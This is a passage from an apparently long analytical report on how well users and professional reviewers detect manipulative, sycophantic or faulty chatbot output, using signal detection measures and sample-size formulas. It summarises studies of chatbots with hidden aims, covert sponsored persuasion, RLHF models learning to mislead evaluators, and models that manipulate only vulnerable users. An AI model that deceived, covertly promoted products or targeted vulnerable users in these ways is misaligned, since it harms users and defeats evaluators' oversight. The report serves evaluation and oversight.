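| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 |

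People without the tool mostly trusted the chatbot's intentions, and their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards its hidden aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with the tool. But the average bias rating from people without the tool was slightly above the midpoint of 4, and individual ratings varied widely, so many of them must have thought the advice was one-sided. They may still have thought it was well meant.

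These ratings can't be turned into a d′, because nobody in the experiment used an honest chatbot. The nearest thing to a baseline is a question participants answered beforehand about whether AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind. The group without DISARM averaged 4.60 on that question, lower than the 5.02 they later gave the manipulative chatbot for good intentions, although the two questions aren't quite the same.

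The lower ratings in the DISARM group show how people react to being told about manipulation, not how well they spot it unaided. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice, so the tool didn't have to detect anything either. They had considered working out the tactics from the text alone, but when two of them independently labelled 100 replies, the two agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. If even the researchers disagree about which tactic a reply uses, a user's failure to name the right one is weak evidence that the user missed the manipulation.

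People's ability to spot manipulation clearly depends on how obvious it is. Smith and colleagues first tried an earlier version of the chatbot on 12 volunteers, who often recognised its manipulative intent without needing the tool. One had felt that it "was trying to push me" but hadn't known how until they saw a label for the kind of pressure. These volunteers were well educated and recruited through the researchers' own networks, so they may have been unusually alert. The chatbot's high ratings in the main experiment were for a later version, which the researchers had made subtler so that it would be harder to catch.

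People also rarely confront a chatbot about its motives, even when they have reason to. The DISARM group questioned or challenged the chatbot's intentions in 4.6% of their messages and offered no resistance in 40.5%. They disputed its claims much more often. A company that searched its chat logs for accusations of manipulation would miss most of the conversations in which users had reason to make one.

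### Suspicion of a neutral assistant

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the comparison that the DISARM study lacks. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as a conflict with somebody else. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One group discussed the options with a neutral assistant, another with an assistant that had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third with an assistant that had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

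In the decisions about money, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant and about a third with the neutral one. Most still found the manipulative assistants helpful. The share was 87% for the assistant with only a hidden aim and 79% for the one that also had the tactics, compared with 98% for the neutral assistant.

Some people commented that the assistant might have an ulterior motive, although the researchers didn't ask about this. In the money decisions, 13.2% did so when the assistant had a hidden aim, and 28.9% when it also had the tactics. No one suspected the neutral assistant. The tactics apparently made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

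Many misses and almost no false alarms could mean that most people noticed nothing, or that they had a cautious criterion for voicing suspicion. With about 39 people in each group, and counting the usual half a false alarm instead of none, d′ is about 1.1 for the assistant with only a hidden aim and 1.7 for the one with tactics. The criterion is around 1.5, which is very cautious. These estimates are fragile, since two suspicious comments about the neutral assistant would have reduced the d′ values to about 0.5 and 1.1. Even so, they suggest that people stayed silent partly because they were reluctant to voice a suspicion.

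Suspicion was rarer in the emotional decisions, ranging from 2.5% for the neutral assistant to 9.7% for the one with tactics, and this difference could be due to chance. People may have less reason to look for a motive behind warm, reassuring advice about a conflict than behind repeated recommendations of the same product.

### Advertising inside the answers

Users are more likely to meet hidden advertising than any other form of deception, because companies have an obvious reason to pay for it. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when the operator nudged them to. A chatbot can mislead users without stating anything false, by leaving out the reason for its recommendation.

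Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book that they expected to receive. A computer had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which treated sponsored books in one of four ways:

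- The chatbot showed them first but described every book neutrally.
- It tried to persuade people to choose them.
- It tried to persuade people while hiding that it was doing so.
- It tried to persuade people, but they had a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book.

When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but didn't try to persuade people, 26.8% chose a sponsored book. Persuasion raised this to 61.2%, or to 40.7% when the chatbot hid its intent. Afterwards, 22.3% of the people it had tried to persuade said they had noticed bias, as did 14.6% of those it had tried to persuade covertly.

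These percentages need a false alarm rate too. The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally. It did list sponsored books first, so some of those reports may have been justified, but the group still shows how often people become suspicious when the chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. Setting these results beside those of the previous experiment gives the following estimates:

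| Experiment | Suspected the manipulative assistant | Suspected the comparison assistant | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, money, hidden aim | 13.2% | 0% | 1.1 |
| Sabour and colleagues, money, hidden aim and tactics | 28.9% | 0% | 1.7 |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotions, hidden aim | 8.1% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotions, hidden aim and tactics | 9.7% | 2.5% | 0.7 |
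| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion | 22.3% | About 10% | 0.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion | 14.6% | About 10% | 0.2 |

The book experiment's estimates are more reliable because it had about 400 people per group. They suggest that telling a chatbot to hide its persuasion roughly halves people's ability to notice it. This leaves a d′ of 0.2, close to that of the festival's players, who knew that one suspect was deceptive but faced a model trying not to get caught.

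People who noticed the bias were usually right about which books were promoted. Of the books they named, 80% were sponsored when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 68% when it hid its intent. Salvi and colleagues also report a combined detection score of 17.9% for open persuasion and 9.5% for hidden persuasion, but this score gives zero to everyone who reported no bias, even though some of them might have picked out the promoted books in a forced choice.

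The label and the warning raised the combined score only to 35.1%, even though the labels identified the sponsored books. The researchers suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's behaviour. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias. 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the label.

As in the detective game, the wording contained clues. The chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, or 29 more when it was hiding its intent. But the tactic most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book was adding caveats and warnings to the descriptions of other books. Shoppers may not recognise this as advertising, because a warning that a novel starts slowly will probably seem honest to them.

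*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 179 participants used chatbots running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, some of which worked relevant brands into almost every suitable answer. Depending on the version, 67% to 88% of the people who saw advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. Several assumed that the chatbot had mentioned well-known companies because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of those whose chatbot displayed a "sponsored" notice didn't see it.

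People rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful when they contained unlabelled advertising than when they contained no advertising, partly because some people mistook product links for sources. The size of this effect is uncertain because the study had only about 30 people per version. But a company comparing user ratings could conclude that hidden advertisements had improved its chatbot.

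Users may be able to avoid some hidden promotion without detecting it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short prompts that a user could add to a request. The most effective reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and eliminated them in two OpenAI models.

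## Do experts catch the subtle errors in a model's work?

Most people in the experiments on deception had no good way to check what the chatbot told them. Professionals who review AI output in their own field can compare it with what they know, so they should be harder to mislead. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the AI's work and counting how many the professionals catch.

### Doctors answering their patients

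Many American clinics let patients write to their doctor through a website, and some now use AI to draft the replies. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four drafts contained an error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

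PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed about two thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least another fifth edited the draft but left the error in. An edited reply is therefore poor evidence that the physician checked the medical content.

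Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% called them safe to use. These opinions are more reasonable than they look, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and most physicians hadn't noticed most of the errors.

The physicians were working through an inbox, so the experiment shows how often doctors miss errors while trying to answer patients. Doctors looking for errors would probably catch more. The sample was small, so 13 misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate from 43% to 82%.

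The experiment didn't measure false alarms, so it can't show how well the physicians told faulty drafts from sound ones. Catching a third of the errors implies a d′ of about 1.2 if they needlessly changed the medical content of 5% of the sound drafts, but 0.4 if they did so with 20%. Every message came with a draft, so we don't know how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made without one. A doctor who hadn't kept up with the vaccine guidance might have given the same outdated advice.

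There was also no second model to compare. If another model had made two errors instead of four in 18 drafts, doctors who catch a third of errors would have found 0.7 errors on average instead of 1.3, which is too small a difference to reliably tell the models apart.

Doctors seem to be choosier in real clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three live trials of GPT-4 in which staff used 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. A discarded draft can't harm anyone, so the miss rate in the experiment overstates how often a faulty draft would have reached a patient in those clinics. But GPT-4 is an old model, and doctors may use better drafts more often. Careful checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), about a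 study of 146,000 conversations, reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves.

### A test that counted false alarms

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both hits and false alarms. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores with its reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed any of its scores.

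The raters objected to 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. Both values are almost the same as those of the reluctant reviewer in the first section's example.

Larger errors were easier to see. The raters caught 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, which were at the wrong end of the scale. At a false alarm rate of 10%, d′ rises from 0.7 for two-point errors to 1.4 for four-point errors.

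Dong and colleagues also report that raters seldom changed their own scores after seeing a planted error, and conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. A simpler explanation is that the raters had scored each video before they saw the AI's version, so anyone who spotted a bad AI score had good reason to keep their own.

Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores. The researchers kept only planted errors that a rater could verify from the video. Errors that require outside knowledge would probably have been harder to catch.

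### Programmers, lawyers and scientists

The evidence from other professions is thinner. The nearest equivalent for programming is an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, which *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises. They gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure method of scrambling data such as passwords. Warnings and changes to the prompts did not overcome the participants' reliance on it.

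In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code with planted faults. Some passages were labelled as AI-written, although humans had written all of the code. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The researchers didn't score how many faults people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

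Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals repairs to insecure code by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet side by side and asked them to choose one. Both repairs passed the relevant tests, so the choice had no right answer and can't show who would have noticed a faulty repair. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the repairs. Some participants then switched to the supposedly human one, so a reviewer's verdict can evidently depend on who they think wrote the code.

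Lawyers' mistakes leave a public record. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings that cited cases or other sources invented by AI, and the number is growing every year. We can't calculate a miss rate from this count, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers caught before filing, and some of the filings came from people representing themselves. The count is also weak evidence about lawyers' ability to see errors, since anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, and the people who submitted these filings probably didn't look.

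A wrong description of a real case is harder to catch, because a lawyer has to read the case to notice the error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal research tools that gave a plausible account of the law and cited real cases that didn't support it.

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) write in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* that researchers don't yet understand which errors experts notice in AI answers about the scientific literature and which they miss. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also tend to miss omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong.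 Only five of Biro's 20 physicians caught the draft that failed to mention diabetic ketoacidosis.

### Models trained on approval

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the errors models make on their own, because companies train models to produce answers that people approve of. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training doesn't penalise types of error that evaluators can't see, and it may even reward the model for making its errors less visible.

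In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Some answers came from a model before RLHF and others from the same model afterwards. The model had to answer questions about a long text in one task and write programs in the other. RLHF made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often after RLHF, by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The paper calls these acceptances false positives, but this report calls them misses.

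Lower sensitivity probably explains part of the increase, because the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. People with more time or better tests might have caught many of them. The models were also far weaker than today's.

Later work suggests that such training can hide a fault from most evaluators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. An expert testing such a model would probably be among the other 98% and so would see nothing wrong, however skilled they were. Because the users were simulated, it is uncertain how readily this happens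 with real people.

### When does expertise help?

Expertise helps most when the AI is wrong, so its benefit is easy to overlook. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

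| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the most and least experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points. When the suggestions were wrong, the gap was about 26 points, though even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. A hospital that tested the system only on cases it got right would conclude that experience made almost no difference.

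Other medical studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. It also finds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that the AI's explanations don't reliably help and can make people trust wrong advice more.

The expertise needed to catch an error can be very narrow. In one video that Dong and colleagues used, the narrator put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters had teaching experience, but they needed to know about cells to catch this error. They all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

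Knowledge of a task also doesn't necessarily protect people from changes in their criterion. Benk and Miller had lay people do word puzzles and found that knowledge of the task didn't predict their criterion. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the shift that AI recommendations cause. Their result doesn't establish this, because two groups can have the same average criterion even if one shifts it more than the other when a recommendation appears.

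### Learning to recognise a style

Some people become very good at recognising AI output, though by its style and not its errors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to label articles as human or AI-written. The four who rarely used language models, or didn't use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI (d′ of about 0.1). The five who often used language models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and only 3% to 4% of the human ones (d′ of more than 3). None of them received training or feedback. The majority verdict of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

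To identify AI writing, the more experienced people relied heavily on words that AI favours, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and on formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The people with less experience were about as confident but looked for the wrong things. For example, they took any unusual word as a sign of AI.

This skill doesn't always transfer to a new model. One of the five had never used Claude and relied more than the others on typical AI vocabulary. Their d′ fell from about 4 on GPT-4o's articles to 1.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Another caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, because they mistook its informal touches for signs of a human writer. The other frequent users did well on both models. We can't tell from five people, all of whom had chosen to use AI heavily, how much of the skill came from exposure and how much from talent, but exposure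 is the likelier cause of such a large difference.

Knowing the subject doesn't make up for a lack of this exposure. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, describes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5. Running coaches, and surgeons who review papers for journals, also had difficulty in their own fields.

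The two psychiatrists who judged counselling transcripts in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* did even worse, with a d′ of about 0.2. Their verdicts agreed hardly more often than chance (kappa 0.11), as one would expect if both were mostly guessing. They were right 56% of the time, although they knew that two thirds of the transcripts came from AI and could have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time. The human replies may have been unusually hard to recognise, because a psychiatrist had rewritten them to follow the counselling method as closely as possible.

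Neither study tested whether people can tell two models apart. The frequent users and the psychiatrists had to distinguish AI from humans, which someone can do perfectly without noticing any difference between GPT-4o and Claude.

### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of rare things than of common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

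Later experiments by Wolfe's group attributed this largely to the criterion. When targets were rare, people also raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity changed little. They stopped searching sooner, too. The shift is partly sensible, and the formula for β in the first section gives the criterion that would produce the most correct answers:

| Pictures with a tool | Tools that volunteers missed | Misses with the most accurate criterion |
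|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% |
| 1% | 30% | 53% |

The last column assumes a constant d′ of 2.95, which would produce a 7% miss rate when half of the pictures contain a tool. On this rough estimate, the volunteers became more reluctant to report a tool as tools became rarer, but less so than someone trying only to be right as often as possible.

Professionals show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to the ordinary workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When half the cases in a session had cancer, radiologists missed only 12% of the same cancers.

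If this carries over to AI output, planted-error studies make reviewers look better than they are, because the studies contain too many errors. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 22% of the drafts were faulty. In an older test that Hu and colleagues describe, about 7% of GPT-4's replies to cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. A reviewer with a d′ of 2, aiming only to be right as often as possible, would miss 35% of the faults if 22% of drafts were faulty and 62% if 7% were. Real doctors would probably adjust less to the lower rate, both because Wolfe's volunteers did and because missing a dangerous reply is much worse than rewriting a harmless one.

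Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that the many sound drafts in their study may have reduced the doctors' vigilance. They can't confirm this, since they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts. No experiment described here has done so with text from a language model.

Checking text differs from searching pictures in ways that could make the effect stronger. Baggage screeners know what a knife looks like, but an AI's error can take any form. Wolfe's volunteers also learned after each picture whether they had been right. A doctor who sends a faulty reply may never hear about it, and so may think faults are even rarer than they are. If the reviewer with a d′ of 2 took the share of drafts they flagged as the true fault rate, their estimate would fall from 7% to under 4%. If they then adjusted their criterion to that estimate, they would miss 74% of the faults instead of 62%.

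Wolfe's group found that people caught more rare targets after short bursts in which targets were frequent and they received feedback. A company could do the same by adding known errors to the work its reviewers check and telling them which ones they missed. It would also learn the reviewers' hit rate, and could estimate their false alarm rate from answers it had already confirmed were sound.

The prevalence effect is a particular problem when a company replaces a model. Reviewers who have the same d′ of 2, are used to faults in 2% of answers, and use the most accurate criterion for that rate catch about one fault per 300 answers and miss about five. If the new model's fault rate is 7% and nobody tells them, they will at first keep the same criterion, and will catch about 3.6 faults per 300 answers and miss more than 17.

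## How many people and conversations does a test need?

If reviewers find one fault in 300 answers from an old model and three or four in 300 from its replacement, they may attribute the difference to chance, because such small counts vary a lot. Formal tests have the same problem, but their designers can calculate in advance how much data they need.

### From sensitivity to panel size

Before they start, testers choose what chance they will accept of announcing a difference when everybody is guessing, usually 5%. They also choose the test's power, usually 80%, which means accepting a 20% chance of missing a real difference, and the smallest difference they want to be able to find.

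Suppose the panel gives n answers. If they are all guesses, the share correct will average p₀, the guessing rate, with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1−p₀)/n). To limit false positives to 5%, the testers announce a difference only when the score is at least 1.645 standard deviations above p₀. This multiplier is z_α. If judges are really right with probability p₁, their scores will average p₁, and 80% of scores will be higher than a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. This multiplier is z_β. The panel is just large enough when the two points coincide:

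p₀ + z_α√(p₀(1−p₀)/n) = p₁ − z_β√(p₁(1−p₁)/n)

Solving for n gives an approximate formula, which Christensen sets out for difference tests while preferring exact calculations by computer:

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1−p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

In a two-alternative forced choice with a d′ of 1, p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.76. The top of the fraction is 1.18 and the bottom is 0.26, so n is 4.54², or 21 after rounding up. The same calculation gives these figures for the other tests:

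| d′ | Forced choice | Triangle | Duo-trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 198 | 226 |
| 0.5 | 79 | about 2,740 | about 3,090 |
| 0.24 | 350 | about 53,000 | about 60,000 |

The last row uses the exact score of the festival visitors who tried to identify a deceptive model in the game by Candussio and colleagues. Their 415 games were enough to detect this weak ability. Asking people to pick the odd one out of three replies would have required more than a hundred times as many answers.

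The gap widens because, as d′ shrinks, triangle and duo-trio scores fall towards chance faster than forced-choice scores do. If a small d′ halves, testers need about four times as many answers in a forced-choice test, but about 16 times as many in a triangle or duo-trio test.

Telling judges what to look for therefore helps far more than enlarging the panel. Suppose testers show each judge two replies from one model and one from a more flattering model, and the difference between the models has a d′ of 1. The testers need 198 answers if they ask which reply is the odd one out, but only about 16 if they ask which is the most flattering. They can ask the second question only if they already know what kind of difference they are looking for.

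The formula's figures are slightly too low because it treats the number of correct answers as continuous. For a forced choice with a d′ of 1, an exact calculation gives 23 answers instead of 21. For Christensen's example, a triangle test with a d′ of 0.9, the formula gives 291 answers and the exact calculation 297. Rounding 297 up to 300 lowers the power from 80.2% to 77.4%, because the pass mark has to be a whole number and sometimes rises by one when only a few answers are added. Christensen finds that the power stays above 80% only from 318 answers onwards, so it makes sense to recruit a few more people than the formula suggests.

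### The argument over amplifiers

Many blind tests had found no audible difference between good amplifiers, and some audio engineers in the 1980s concluded that there was none. Leventhal (1986), a psychologist, replied that tests with few trials were systematically unfair to people who believed they could hear a difference.

A typical ABX test had 16 trials. Leventhal explained in a letter to Stereophile magazine that a listener had to get at least 12 right to pass at the usual 5% significance level. A listener who could hear a faint difference and was right 60% of the time would fail such a test 83% of the time. With 50 trials this listener would still fail 66% of the time, and with 100 trials 38%. The formula above gives about 153 trials for 80% power.

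Lowering the pass mark from 12 to 9 would reduce this listener's risk of failing to 28%, but 40% of people who heard no difference would then pass. Reducing both risks at once requires more trials or a listener who is right more often.

In his reply, reproduced in Stereophile, the audio enthusiast Thomas Nousaine pointed out that audiophiles usually described the differences as easy to hear. If listeners answered correctly 90% of the time, a 16-trial test would miss the difference less than 2% of the time. Sixteen trials are enough to refute someone who says that two amplifiers, or two chatbots, are obviously different, but they can't rule out a subtle difference.

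Nousaine also argued that testers should pick recordings in which the difference is present. Even if it occurs in only 1% of music, they can use that 1% in every trial. Chatbot testers do the same when they choose prompts that give a model a chance to misbehave.

Pooling small tests can reveal a difference that many of them miss individually. *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments in which people tried to tell high-resolution audio, which stores more detail than a CD, from standard audio. They were right in 6,736 of 12,645 trials, or 53.3%, which guessing would almost never produce. Yet ten of the experiments had not reached statistical significance on their own. An experiment needs about 1,440 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a score of 53.3%, and only three had that many.

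Listeners did much better in experiments that trained them first, scoring about 60%, according to Scientific American's *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)*. At that score, a test needs about 153 trials instead of 1,440. Training was not randomly assigned across the experiments, and many that included it also used longer recordings, so some of the improvement may have another cause. Small experiments that found nothing may also have gone unpublished. Still, the result suggests that testers of chatbots should consider spending part of their budget on practice examples with answers before recruiting more judges.

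### Showing that two models are equivalent

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) warn in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a company replacing a model can't use a non-significant result to show that users can't tell the difference.

Suppose 24 people take a forced-choice test and 12 are right, the number expected from guessing. The true share of correct answers could still plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 66% (a 90% interval). At 66%, d′ would be nearly 0.6, which food scientists consider perceptible.

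To support a claim of equivalence, testers reverse the usual test. They start by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and declare equivalence only if the data make that assumption implausible.

If the margin is 55% correct (a d′ of about 0.18) and people are really guessing, then for 80% power

n = [(1.645 × √(0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.50 × 0.50)) / 0.05]² = 615

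Lowering the margin from 55% to 52.5% raises the number of answers needed to about 2,470. These figures assume that people do no better than chance. If people are really right 52% of the time, which is still within the 55% margin, a test using that margin needs about 1,700 answers.

Forced-choice tests of sycophancy also need a lower limit on the score, because users may clearly perceive a difference but call the wrong model sycophantic. They seemed likely to do this in the political experiments, where only the disagreeable chatbot struck them as biased. Reiss describes a listening experiment in which three of 16 people picked the wrong recording suspiciously often. Tomek and colleagues recommend two one-sided tests, which here would rule out scores above 55% and below 45% and take about 850 answers. This is the same as declaring equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval is between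 45% and 55%.

One of the experiments Reiss analysed shows that the conclusion can depend on the margin. Listeners were right in 276 of 554 trials, and the researchers reported that people could not detect a difference. If the trials were independent, the 90% interval runs from 46.3% to 53.3%. The experiment therefore meets a margin of 45% to 55%, but it can't exclude the 53.3% that Reiss found by pooling all the experiments. Some of the high-resolution recordings may also have contained no high-resolution sound, in which case listeners had nothing to detect in them and more trials would not have helped.

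An interval can also extend just outside the margin. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reanalysed two experiments with non-significant results, using a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. One effect was 0.015, with its whole interval inside the margin, while the other was −0.102, with part of its interval outside. A reader who looked only at significance would have taken both results as showing no effect, although only the 0.015 result supports that claim.

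There is no standard margin for chatbots. Tomek and colleagues say the choice depends on the subject and on how people will use the result, and they ask researchers to state and justify their margin. For example, regulators comparing versions of a drug require the confidence interval for the ratio between them to fall within 0.80 to 1.25.

A margin can seem strict and still allow a large difference. The duo-trio standard published by ASTM, a standards organisation, expresses differences as the share of people who truly discriminate. Christensen gives an example in which testers want to show that this share is below a third. With 100 duo-trio answers, they can declare the products similar if no more than 58 are correct, which will happen 96% of the time if there is no difference. But in a duo-trio test, a third of people discriminating corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. At that d′, 86% of people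 would pick the more flattering model in a forced choice. Stating the margin as a d′ avoids this problem.

The company should set a separate margin for how much the models' behaviour may differ. If both versions endorse 10% of users' false beliefs, the company would need to test each version on about 3,850 questions, scored against an answer key, to show that their rates differ by less than two percentage points.

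### What a small panel can estimate

Many studies estimate the share of people who notice a problem, rather than test whether anyone does. The debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues had only 24 students, so the interval for the share who described the sycophancy was wide, at about 15% to 49%. Quadrupling the number of students roughly halves the uncertainty, so with 96 students and the same share, the interval would be 21% to 39%. Estimating the share to within five percentage points either way would take about 320 students.

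The missing control group is students who use the same chatbot twice. The number of people needed depends on how many of these students would call one of the identical chatbots more agreeable. If 5% did, about 30 people in each group would be enough to distinguish this from the 29% who described the sycophancy. If 20% did, it would take about 280 in each group. A small pilot study with identical chatbots would help testers plan the main study.

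### Rare misbehaviour

Panels that compare chosen replies can be fairly small because every trial gives them something to detect. In ordinary use, most conversations contain no misbehaviour at all. Suppose model A misleads users in 1% of conversations and model B in 3%. To compare the two rates, p_A and p_B, testers need this many conversations with each model:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1−p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B))]² / (p_B − p_A)²

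Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The multiplier is 1.96 instead of 1.645 because the testers don't know in advance which model is worse and have to allow for a difference in either direction.

| Observer | Rate of reports, A and B | Conversations per model |
|---|---|---|
| Notices every case, no false alarms | 1% and 3% | about 770 |
| Notices 30% of cases, no false alarms | 0.3% and 0.9% | about 2,600 |
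| Notices 30% of cases, flags 5% of sound conversations | 5.25% and 5.75% | about 33,000 |

If users miss 70% of the cases, a test needs more than three times as many conversations. A 5% false alarm rate increases that number about a further twelvefold, because most reports then concern conversations in which the model did nothing wrong. A company that relies on user reports would therefore gain a lot by having someone check each report before counting it.

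An individual user has no hope of gathering this much evidence. After 50 conversations:

| | Model A (1%) | Model B (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having met at least one case | 39% | 78% |
| Chance of having noticed one, if the user notices 30% | 14% | 36% |

So nearly two thirds of model B's users will have noticed nothing after 50 conversations, although most of them will have been misled at least once. Comparing experiences with a friend helps only a little. If one friend uses A and the other uses B, there is a 55% chance that neither has noticed anything, and a 9% chance that only the user of A, the better model, has noticed something.

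The same arithmetic limits what someone can conclude from seeing no misbehaviour in a trial period. A perfect observer who sees none in 50 conversations can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6%. An observer who notices 30% of cases can rule out only rates above about 19%. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of conversations, a perfect observer must see no misbehaviour in about 300 conversations, and the observer who notices 30% of cases must see none in about 1,000.

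Nousaine's advice about recordings applies here too. If testers find prompts that raise the models' rates of misbehaviour to 10% and 30%, a perfect observer needs about 62 conversations per model instead of 770. The result would apply only to those prompts.

A test also needs fewer judgments if each one covers several replies from each model. In the earlier example of two models that endorse 10% and 21% of users' false beliefs, the judge was right 55.5% of the time with one reply from each model and 75% with ten. A test therefore needs about 510 judgments with single replies, but only 23 with sets of ten. The panel also reads fewer pairs of replies, 230 instead of 510, because a judge can weigh ten pairs together instead of guessing whenever a single pair shows no difference.

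### Many answers from one person

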